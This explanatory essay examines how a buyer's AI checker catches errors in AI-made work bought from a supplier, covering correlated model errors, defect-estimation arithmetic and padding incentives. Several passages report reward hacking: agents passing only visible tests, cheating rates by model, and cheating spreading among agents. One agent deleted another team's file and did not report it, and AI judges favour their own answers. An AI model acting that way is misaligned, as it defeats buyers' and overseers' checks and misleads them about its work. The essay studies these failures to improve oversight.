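# AI systems that check AI-made work bought from another organisation

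## How one organisation's AI checks another's work, and the arithmetic of missed errors

Companies and public bodies increasingly buy work produced by a supplier's AI, such as code and consultancy reports, and receive invoices and insurance claims prepared by AI. Many use their own AI to check these before they pay. How much this protects them depends on how often the checking AI misses errors, whether it misses the same errors as the supplier's AI, and what the supplier stands to gain from a missed error.

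### A software purchase

A retailer orders a stock-control program from a software firm. The firm passes the order to an AI coding agent, which writes the program. Another AI at the firm, possibly the same model with different instructions, tests the program and sends back whatever fails. The firm then delivers the code with an invoice. The retailer's AI checks the code against the order, and the retailer pays if that AI raises no serious objection.

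In this purchase, the software firm is the *supplier* and the retailer is the *buyer*. The AI that wrote the program is the *producer*. An AI that examines the work is a *checker*, and the supplier and the buyer each have one. A *defect* is anything in the work that the buyer would reject if it knew about it, such as a crash when the stock list is empty or an invoice line for forty hours that nobody worked. A checker's *detection rate* is the share of defects that it flags. Defective work that the checker passes is a *false acceptance*, and sound work that it flags as defective is a *false alarm*. Both matter, because a checker that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate but wouldn't help anyone tell sound work from defective work.

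Current systems vary widely. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent research papers and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. The highest detection rate was 71% on the astrophysics papers and 81% on the machine-learning papers. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies. The choice of model mattered most, and three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points.

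A *model family* is a group of models from one developer, built on the same base or by the same recipe. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than expected by chance. They can occur across model families as well as within one. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of defect that the producer tends to introduce and the checker tends to miss, such as a wrong assumption about time zones. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or text like it, above equally good work. *Gaming* means shaping work to pass the check, or to be paid more, without making it better.

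*Outside evidence* consists of facts that neither AI generated, such as test results, treatment records or a library catalogue. It can help a checker find errors that rereading the text would not reveal. One system that Zubeldia and colleagues ran always fetched the papers cited for a claim and checked the claim against them. In astrophysics, it caught 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no similar lead in machine learning, apparently because the models could recall that literature without fetching it.

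### What the boundary between organisations changes

A firm that uses one AI to check another's work internally can also miss errors, but it has information that a buyer lacks. It can read the producing AI's logs, including the instructions, abandoned drafts and failed tests, whereas a buyer receives only the delivered files. If a coding agent deleted a failing test, the log would record the deletion, but the delivered files would contain only tests that pass.

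For ordinary mistakes this loss may be small. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) compared a model reviewing work in the conversation that produced it with the same model reviewing only the finished work in a fresh session. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the original conversation 27.1% on F1, which combines errors found with false alarms avoided. The difference was not significant. This is weak evidence, because the reviewers also differed in whether they saw the original request and Song could not verify all the session records. The study also used planted mistakes, whereas the missing logs would probably matter most for detecting shortcuts and padding.

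The buyer may not know which model did the work. A contract can require the supplier to name it, but suppliers change models and may use several on one job. A buyer who wants a checker from a different model family then has to guess which family to avoid.

The buyer and the supplier also have different interests. Within one firm, the people who run the producer and the people who run the checker work for the same employer, which loses when a defect gets through. When the work is bought from another organisation, the supplier may be paid before a defect is discovered, and it gains what the buyer loses from an inflated charge. The supplier can also test the work on a likely checker before delivery, since anyone can rent most commercial models, and revise it until it passes. This benefits both organisations if the revisions remove defects, but the supplier is gaming the check if they only change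 the wording that triggered the flag.

### Honest errors, shortcuts and padding

An honest model error is a mistake nobody intended, such as the producer misreading the order or getting a formula wrong. The supplier would usually fix it once told.

A model can also take a shortcut that nobody at the supplier asked for, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". For example, a coding agent might write a function that returns the right answers only for the test cases. The behaviour is widespread. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, states in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

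How often an agent cheats depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security firm launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking benchmark. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent told to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The firm ran each scenario only five times, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking among the best models is therefore uncertain, though the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide to be chance. These rates are per run in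 test scenarios and don't measure the share of delivered code that contains a shortcut. Still, a buyer who doesn't know which model the supplier used is missing important information about the work.

How a buyer announces its check may also matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told AI agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, roughly as a buyer's acceptance clause does. In the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's submission, 33% cheated. Rejection did little to reduce cheating, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% then cheated too. If a supplier's agents share a record of past submissions, one false acceptance by the buyer could lead to many more shortcuts.

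Padding is a deliberate human decision, as when a supplier bills for hours that nobody worked or a hospital claims for a more expensive treatment than the patient received. This is true even if the supplier does it through its AI, by instructing it to describe every task in the most expensive terms it can.

Honest errors, shortcuts and padding each need a different calculation. Honest errors do not depend on what the buyer's checker is good at, so a fixed miss rate describes them fairly well. Shortcuts are concentrated in the parts of the work that the visible tests do not cover. The supplier adapts padding to the checker, and the amount depends on how much it expects to get away with.

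### Two checks and the defects that both miss

Suppose the retailer orders 1,000 items, each a small piece of code that a checker can pass or flag, and 50 are defective. The supplier's checker and the buyer's checker each miss a share q = 0.2 of the defects, so either one alone finds 40 and misses 10. This miss rate is a generous assumption, close to the best result in the peer-review experiment.

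If the misses are independent, the probability that both checkers miss a given defect is q² = 0.04, so on average 50 × 0.04 = 2 defects survive.

The reckoning fails when the misses are correlated. Score each defect 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if the checker catches it. For each checker, this score has mean q and variance q(1−q). If the two scores have correlation r, their covariance is r·q(1−q), and the probability that both equal 1 is the product of the means plus the covariance:

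P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1−q)

With q = 0.2, the probability that both checkers miss a defect is 0.04 + 0.16r. At r = 0.5 it is 0.12, and they both miss 6 defects. At r = 1 it is 0.2, and they both miss 10, as many as a single checker would. To get back to 2 missed defects at r = 0.5, both checkers would have to cut their miss rates from 20% to about 7.5%.

The buyer meets this problem in a particular form, because its checker comes last. The supplier's checker has already removed 40 defects, and the buyer's checker faces the 10 that remain. Dividing the formula by q gives the probability that it misses one of these:

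P(buyer's checker misses, given that the supplier's did) = q + r(1−q)

At r = 0.5 this is 0.6, so a checker that detects 80% of defects in general finds only 40% of the defects that reach it. Even if the retailer measured the 80% correctly, it could still overestimate the share of defects its checker finds in this purchase.

Two models' misses can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose that any checker finds two thirds of the defects, and that each checker independently misses 60% of the remaining third. The average miss rate is again 20%, but both checkers miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the hard third, which is 6 of the 50. This matches the r = 0.5 case without any shared training. Using a different model family may remove the part of r that comes from shared habits, but it does less to reduce the part that comes from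 difficulty.

If each checker wrongly flags 5% of the 950 sound items, it raises about 48 false alarms, more than the 40 real defects it finds, and somebody has to sort the false alarms from the defects. A buyer who runs two checkers could reduce this work by rejecting only the items that both flag, but at r = 0.5 that rule lets 14 defects through, more than one checker alone would miss.

### Estimating how many defects are left

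The retailer does not know that there are 50 defects. It sees only what the checkers flag. There is a standard way to estimate a total from two incomplete searches, called capture-recapture, and it comes from wildlife biology. A biologist catches n1 animals, marks them and lets them go. A later catch brings in n2 animals, of which m carry a mark. If the share of marked animals in the second catch equals their share in the whole population, the population is

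N = n1·n2/m

For software, each defect corresponds to an animal and each checker to a catch. Both checkers have to examine the same version before anyone repairs it, so in practice the buyer would run two checkers of its own on the delivery.

The method works when the checkers' misses are independent. Each checker finds 40 defects, including 32 that both find, so the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. Together they have found 48, and the buyer correctly infers that 2 remain. If the misses are correlated with r = 0.5, each checker still finds 40, but both find 36 of the same defects, so the estimate falls to 44.4. Together they have found 44, and the buyer concludes that almost none remain, although 6 do.

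| Correlation r | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated left | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 48 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 33.6 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 44 | 44.4 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

When two checkers tend to miss the same defects, the estimate of remaining defects shrinks as more defects survive. Subtracting the defects found from the estimated total leaves (n1−m)(n2−m)/m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of defects each checker found and m is the number both found. The estimate therefore depends on the defects that only one checker found, and correlated checkers produce few of those. A buyer would see close agreement between two AI checkers if the work were nearly clean after the repairs, but also if both checkers missed the same kinds of defects.

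Software engineers found this problem with human inspectors long ago. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared several versions of the estimate with the known defect counts in requirements documents that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best versions, which allow some defects to be harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions, and they proposed a correction based on past experience.

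Running four AI checkers costs far less than hiring four engineers, but four runs of one model do not satisfy the advice to use at least four inspectors, because they can all miss the same defects. A defect that none of them can detect will not appear in any of their lists, so no formula that works from those lists can recover it.

An older alternative is to plant defects. If the retailer hides 20 defects in the code and its checker finds 16, the detection rate appears to be 80%. If the checker also finds 40 real defects, the retailer would then estimate that the code contains 50. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to Mills, and they cite Musa's objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. The same objection applies to benchmarks of AI reviewers, most of which rely on planted errors, so their detection rates are probably best read as upper bounds for real defects.

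### When padding pays

So far the number of defects has been fixed. A supplier who pads an invoice chooses the number, and can choose it with the buyer's check in mind. Let a padded charge be worth g to the supplier, let d be the probability that the buyer catches it, and let F be the fine if that happens, on top of losing the charge. With probability 1−d the supplier keeps g, and with probability d it pays F. On average, padding pays when

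g(1−d) > dF

To deter a supplier who cares only about money, the fine must exceed g(1−d)/d, where g is the gain from an undetected overcharge and d is the chance of detection. For a padded charge of $10,000, halving d from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the necessary fine sixfold, from $2,500 to $15,000.

The chance of detection can fall that far even if the checker doesn't change. The buyer might examine only half of the charges, or the supplier might first run its padded charges through its own AI and submit only those that pass. If that AI and the buyer's checker each miss 20% of padding, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the buyer catches only 40% of the padded charges it receives, for the same reason as with the code, and the supplier profits from the rest.

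Many buyers' first instinct on finding a bad charge is to strike it out and pay the rest. Then F = 0, and the condition becomes g(1−d) > 0, which holds unless the checker catches every bad charge. At d = 0.8 the supplier still makes $2,000 per attempt on average, and at d = 0.4 it makes $6,000. Better detection reduces this return but never makes it negative. However, a supplier who expects years of further orders, and would lose them if caught, already faces a large F even if the contract sets no fine.

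Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game, in which the buyer also counts its costs. If the buyer checks every charge and the fine is high enough, nobody pads and the checking looks like waste. If it stops checking, padding returns. The two sides settle on a mixture in which the buyer checks some charges and the supplier pads some. Suppose a check costs $100, catches 80% of padding when the buyer runs it, and leads to a $15,000 fine paid to the buyer. The buyer then checks half of the charges, which brings d to 0.4, so padding gains the supplier nothing on average. The supplier pads one charge in 200, because at that rate the buyer's expected recovery from a check, 0.005 × 0.8 × $25,000, equals the check's $100 cost. If AI cuts the price of a check to $1, padding falls to one charge in 20,000. Buyers gain from cheaper checks only if there is a fine, because with F = 0 there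 is no such balance and the supplier pads every time.

Large fines also penalise honest suppliers when the checker raises false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of honest charges and the buyer fines the supplier $15,000 each time, an honest supplier loses an average of $750 per charge and will raise its prices or leave. A flag also doesn't show whether a wrong charge came from padding, an honest mistake or a model's shortcut, since any of them can produce the same invoice line. A buyer who wants to fine padding, rather than just remove it from the bill, needs outside evidence of what the supplier did, such as access logs or time records that the supplier's AI did not write.

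## How often different models make the same mistakes

How much a second check adds depends on r, the correlation between the two checkers' misses, and the sums above use an assumed value for r. Researchers began measuring shared mistakes among human programmers forty years ago and among AI models in 2025.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming is a method for building very reliable software. Several people write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass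 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

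Knight and Leveson suggested that the programs shared faults because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and because testing tends to remove one-off faults and leave the shared ones. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. The effect of testing matters to a buyer, who receives only work that has already passed the supplier's tests. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

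*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The main cause of the shared failures was that agents from several vendors computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

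Using different agents reduced shared failures only slightly. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent. However, none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

Ron and colleagues also let every possible trio of programs vote, which cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. They consider this strong support for the method. I give it somewhat less weight, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs easily outvote it. The worst trios still failed 419 tests, because the vote is wrong when two of the three programs share a fault.

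### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared mistakes across hundreds of AI models. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the paper considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

The researchers used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They hand-labelled 450 of the 1,800 résumé and job pairs, then measured how closely the models' deviations from these human ratings correlated with one another.

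| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% | n/a |
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% | n/a |

The chance levels differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options and most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Some of the similarities would be hard for a buyer to foresee. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

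A regression then related each pair's agreement to what the two models had in common. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, and had no significant effect on the résumé ratings. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with that information. Agreement was also higher, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, two such models from different developers would therefore typically share more wrong answers than two average models from the same developer.

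Even models with nothing in common might share more errors than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a test of 15 models, those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. To account for this, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, took each pair among 18 models and used the other 16 to estimate how hard each question was and how popular each wrong option was. They still found significantly more shared errors than these two factors explain. In pairs with more excess agreement, one model, acting as judge, also approved the other's wrong answers more often (a correlation of about 0.5).

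### Why a judge overrates weaker models

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, as happens when an AI judge has no reference solution. The judges systematically overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

Suppose that a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks an answer right whenever it matches its own. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, including 5 of the 20 that the judge gets wrong. The judge makes two kinds of error in marking it:

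- It rejects those 5 correct answers, because they differ from its own.
- On the other 15 questions that the judge gets wrong, the weaker model is wrong too. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the judge approves 9 wrong answers.

The weaker model therefore scores 60 − 5 + 9 = 64. If the two had matched only at the chance rate of one third, the judge would have approved 5 wrong answers and the score would have been 60. In this example, the extra agreement on wrong answers accounts for all 4 points of the overrating.

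A stronger model might answer 90 questions correctly, including 12 of the 20 that the judge gets wrong. The judge rejects those 12 correct answers and approves about 5 of the model's 8 wrong answers to the rest of the 20, so the model scores about 83 instead of 90.

A buyer whose checker is a generation behind the supplier's model could reject good work that is beyond the checker's ability and accept mistakes that both models make. This applies only to the extent that the checker judges the work by comparing it with its own answer. A checker that can run the code or look up a source doesn't need to have the answer beforehand.

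### Do better models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other is worrying, because buyers and suppliers both tend to choose the best models they can afford. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had reported the same pattern a few months earlier, using a different measure, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

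Their measure, CAPA, corrects for accuracy by subtracting the agreement that two independent models would reach anyway:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and their answers are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and they will choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so chance agreement is about 81%. If they actually agree on 88%, their CAPA similarity is about 0.36. Two models with 50% accuracy would agree by chance on only 33% of the questions. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.40, so the weaker pair is more alike even though it agrees much less often. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near tie between two options doesn't count as a firm choice.

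Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar to each other on both benchmarks. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. The researchers also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without a reference solution. The judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

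Most of the models in both studies are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses, asking each model which response was better. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right about 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different developers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40).

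With only two options, two models that are both wrong have made the same choice, so this correlation is the same kind of quantity as r. If each judge errs on 8% of pairs and r is 0.56, a judge will err on about 60% of the pairs that another judge gets wrong. Three such judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. When a benchmark lists the wrong answer as correct, every good model makes the same apparent error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question where the listed answer was B and all four models tested answered D. The problem grows as models improve, because faulty questions then make up a larger share of their apparent errors. If 3% of the labels were wrong, they could account for more than a third of the apparent errors of a model that scores 92%. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels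 at random to test the effect, and the correlation barely moved, but they ran that test on the small models, which make far more real errors. However, the three leading models' accuracy fell to 71% on a second dataset, about safety, and their errors were still correlated at 0.60. A few wrong labels couldn't produce that, but judgements about safety are partly a matter of taste, and the models may share a taste that differs from the human raters'.

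In a study of code, by contrast, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and compared which tests their programs failed. On a scale where 0 means independence, the least correlated pair of models scored 0.80 and the most correlated pair of weak models scored 2.40. The researchers think stronger models avoid the simple mistakes that weak models have in common. Repeated attempts by one strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

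These results don't necessarily conflict. Nogueira and colleagues mostly used small or older models, and when they used a strong model, they often paired it with a much weaker one. Hossain and colleagues likewise found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that in text classification, the errors of generative models overlapped about 2.2 times as much with one another as with those of RoBERTa, an older kind of language model. So models of very different strength or type seem to make different mistakes, while the best models of a given year seem to make fairly similar ones, though that similarity is less certain for code than for exam questions and judging. This makes the buyer's choice of checker awkward, because the model whose errors are most independent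 may also make many more of them.

### Forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026) found one of the largest correlations between models' errors in this literature, but it is also one of the least informative. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of events in 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were very confident and right. The correlation was then 0.78, which suggests that leaked answers did not produce it.

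The bigger problem is that an error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models' errors contain the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If forecasters guessed independently at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happened, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04. Any two forecasters' errors would then have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86. A figure of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models share mistakes. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The résumé ratings that Kim and colleagues studied have a milder form of the same problem, since any quirk in a human rating enters every model's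 error.

Models can make the same mistakes outside multiple-choice tests too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unknown quantities, with no options to choose from. After extreme items and the general trend for errors to depend on the size of the answer were removed, the correlation between two models' errors was still 0.60 to 0.69. It was no higher within a model family than across families, and likely mistakes in the answer key explained little of it.

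### From shared answers to missed defects

Agreement on wrong answers is a different measure from r, though the two are easily confused. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions and err independently, so both are wrong on 4%. They could choose the same wrong option on 60% of those questions, as the average pair does on HELM, and r would still be 0. The HELM figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, and a buyer also needs to know how often that happens.

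Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between two models' failures. On general-knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 0.46 for models from different developers and 0.53 for models from the same developer. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. Together with the results for AI judges, these figures suggest that the r = 0.5 used in the earlier examples is reasonable for two leading models, at least on questions with a definite answer.

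Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models understate how often a large group fails together. In the widest test, all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share that a standard statistical model predicts from those correlations. This result rests on only 17 problems, and wrong answer keys for ten of them would account for the excess. If it holds, a buyer who adds a third and a fourth checker will gain less than the pairwise correlations imply.

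Finding a defect in delivered work differs from answering a question because the buyer's checker must first notice that there is something to ask. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, comes closest to a buyer's position. A small Claude model wrote short programs, and Dong kept 110 that passed the tests the model had seen but failed hidden ones. AI auditors then read each program along with its specification and the visible tests. Three auditors, with 20 readings between them, all missed 57 of the 110. Six auditors, with 40 readings between them, all missed 32. These counts don't give a value for r, because an auditor that catches few defects will share many misses with others by chance alone. The main auditor flagged only 30% of the defective programs in eight readings.

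Two AI raters agreed that in 44 of the 57 misses, the specification never settled what the program should do. The hidden test expected one behaviour, the producer chose another, and the auditors had no grounds for objecting. One of the raters had also run the study, and no human checked the ratings, so the share is uncertain. If the raters are right, these shared misses would come from the specification, and a buyer could reduce them by writing a clearer one. Dong tried this on 32 of the defective programs, adding a rule to each specification that settled the open point. Correct diagnoses rose by 28 percentage points, but the programs came from only 19 problems and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

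## Whether a checker from a different model family catches more

If models tend to overlook the mistakes they would have made themselves, a checker from another family should catch more. Researchers have tested this on puzzles and exam questions, and on code and documents with planted errors.

### Measuring what a check adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models as both solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to graduate science. The checker saw a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about them, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect. The solution came from the checker itself, another model in its family, or a model from a different family.

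To compare these pairings, the researchers defined *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = precision − producer's accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If the producer keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, precision is also the probability that this answer is right. The gain is how much higher that probability is than it would be for the producer's first attempt.

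Suppose a producer gets 70 of 100 answers right, and the checker passes 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It then passes 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its precision is 63/75 = 84%, a gain of 14 points over the producer's 70%. If it passed 70% of the wrong answers instead, it would let through 21, and precision would fall to 63/84 = 75% and the gain to 5 points. The checker's own accuracy is a poor substitute for the gain, because a checker that passed everything would be correct on 70 of the 100 answers but have a gain of zero.

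Verifier gain does not account for the harm from false alarms. In this example, the checker also rejects 7 correct answers. On a benchmark the producer tries again, but a buyer who rejects sound work faces a delay and perhaps a dispute. The measure also assumes unlimited attempts, though the actual improvement followed the predicted gain fairly closely when producers could try up to ten times.

### Strong models checking their own family

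Models that solved more problems also gave more correct verdicts overall. However, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Gains were smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family. Training for reasoning widened this difference. Afterwards, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers but became better at checking other families.

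Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that strong reasoning models already check their work as they go, so a second check by the same model may add little. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The other explanation is that checkers favour solutions that resemble their own. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the other model's, as measured by a standard text-similarity score. Shared mistakes could also explain this, since two models that make the same mistake will often write similar solutions.

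Strong models could also gain less from checking themselves partly because they make fewer errors, and those errors are probably harder to spot. The checker that adds 14 points to the accuracy of a producer at 70% would add only 5 to one at 90%, even if it had no bias towards its own work.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) answers much of this objection. It used medical questions about images and looked only at wrong answers, without telling the checkers which model had written them. It also adjusted for differences between questions and for how readily checkers accepted each producer's errors in general. Every checker was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers.

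A buyer's gain from switching checkers is harder to estimate, because the new checker may also be more capable. *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, scored checkers by AUROC, the probability that a checker ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For every model that answered the questions, checking by another model scored higher than self-checking, with overall scores of 0.821 and 0.726. But the outside checker was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 when checking its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from GPT-5.4's greater ability as a checker.

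A model's brand name is also an imperfect guide to its family. The DeepSeek models in the study by Lu and colleagues are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own larger model, yet the study counts them as a separate family. A buyer who chooses a checker from another developer could likewise get a model closely related to the one that produced the work.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

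The gains also depended on the task, and were largest for mathematics problems, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT. Solving a Sudoku requires searching for digits that fit, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Gains were smaller for questions about science, social science and general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

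A buyer can probably expect more from a checker that re-adds an invoice than from one that has to remember whether a court decided a case as a report describes. The second task calls for outside evidence, which even the producer's own model can use well. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can find errors in its own output because, as a checker, it can concentrate on one claim, take steps that the producer skipped, such as looking up a source or repeating a calculation, and follow a checklist built from past failures. None of these requires a different model. The models that Lu and colleagues tested had no such tools and were small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters.

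### What a buyer's checker gets to see

Song tested longer pieces of work, closer to what a buyer might receive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. The errors included false facts, contradictions and missing functions. Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work under ten conditions, with 90 sessions for each condition.

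The conditions separate several kinds of independence. *Context independence* means that the reviewer hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work. A buyer's checker almost always has this, whether the buyer wants it or not. *Information restriction* also withholds the original request, so the reviewer has only the work itself to judge. The buyer wrote the order, so it can choose whether to show it to the checker.

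Withholding the request raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 26.8% to 29.0% and Flash's from 24.0% to 27.0%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at about 32%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and most of Flash's improvement disappears if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. These results are weak grounds for hiding the order from a checker, particularly because a buyer also cares about departures from the order, which a checker can't recognise without seeing the order.

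Song also tested *temporal independence*, meaning that the reviewer has no memory of an earlier round. When Opus reviewed the work again in the same conversation, its F1 was 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a single review in a fresh session. This was the only condition that differed significantly from the fresh review. When a supplier returns corrected work, the buyer should probably check it in a new session, although Song tested repeated reviews only on unchanged work.

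### The errors that a second model found

In the main comparison, one fresh review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 64, or 42.7%. The difference was statistically significant. None of these reviewers saw the original request.

The counts behind these totals can illustrate a purchase in which Opus is the supplier's checker. Opus found 56 of the 150 errors in its first review and missed 94. A second Opus review found 8 of those 94, while GPT-5.4 found 29, or 31%. GPT-5.4 caught 43% of all 150 errors, so it did worse on the ones Opus had missed. The correlation between the two models' misses is about 0.31, lower than the 0.5 in the earlier examples but still enough to weaken the second check.

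GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 pieces where no session failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is not a significant difference. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one. To do that, Opus would also have to review work produced by GPT-5.4.

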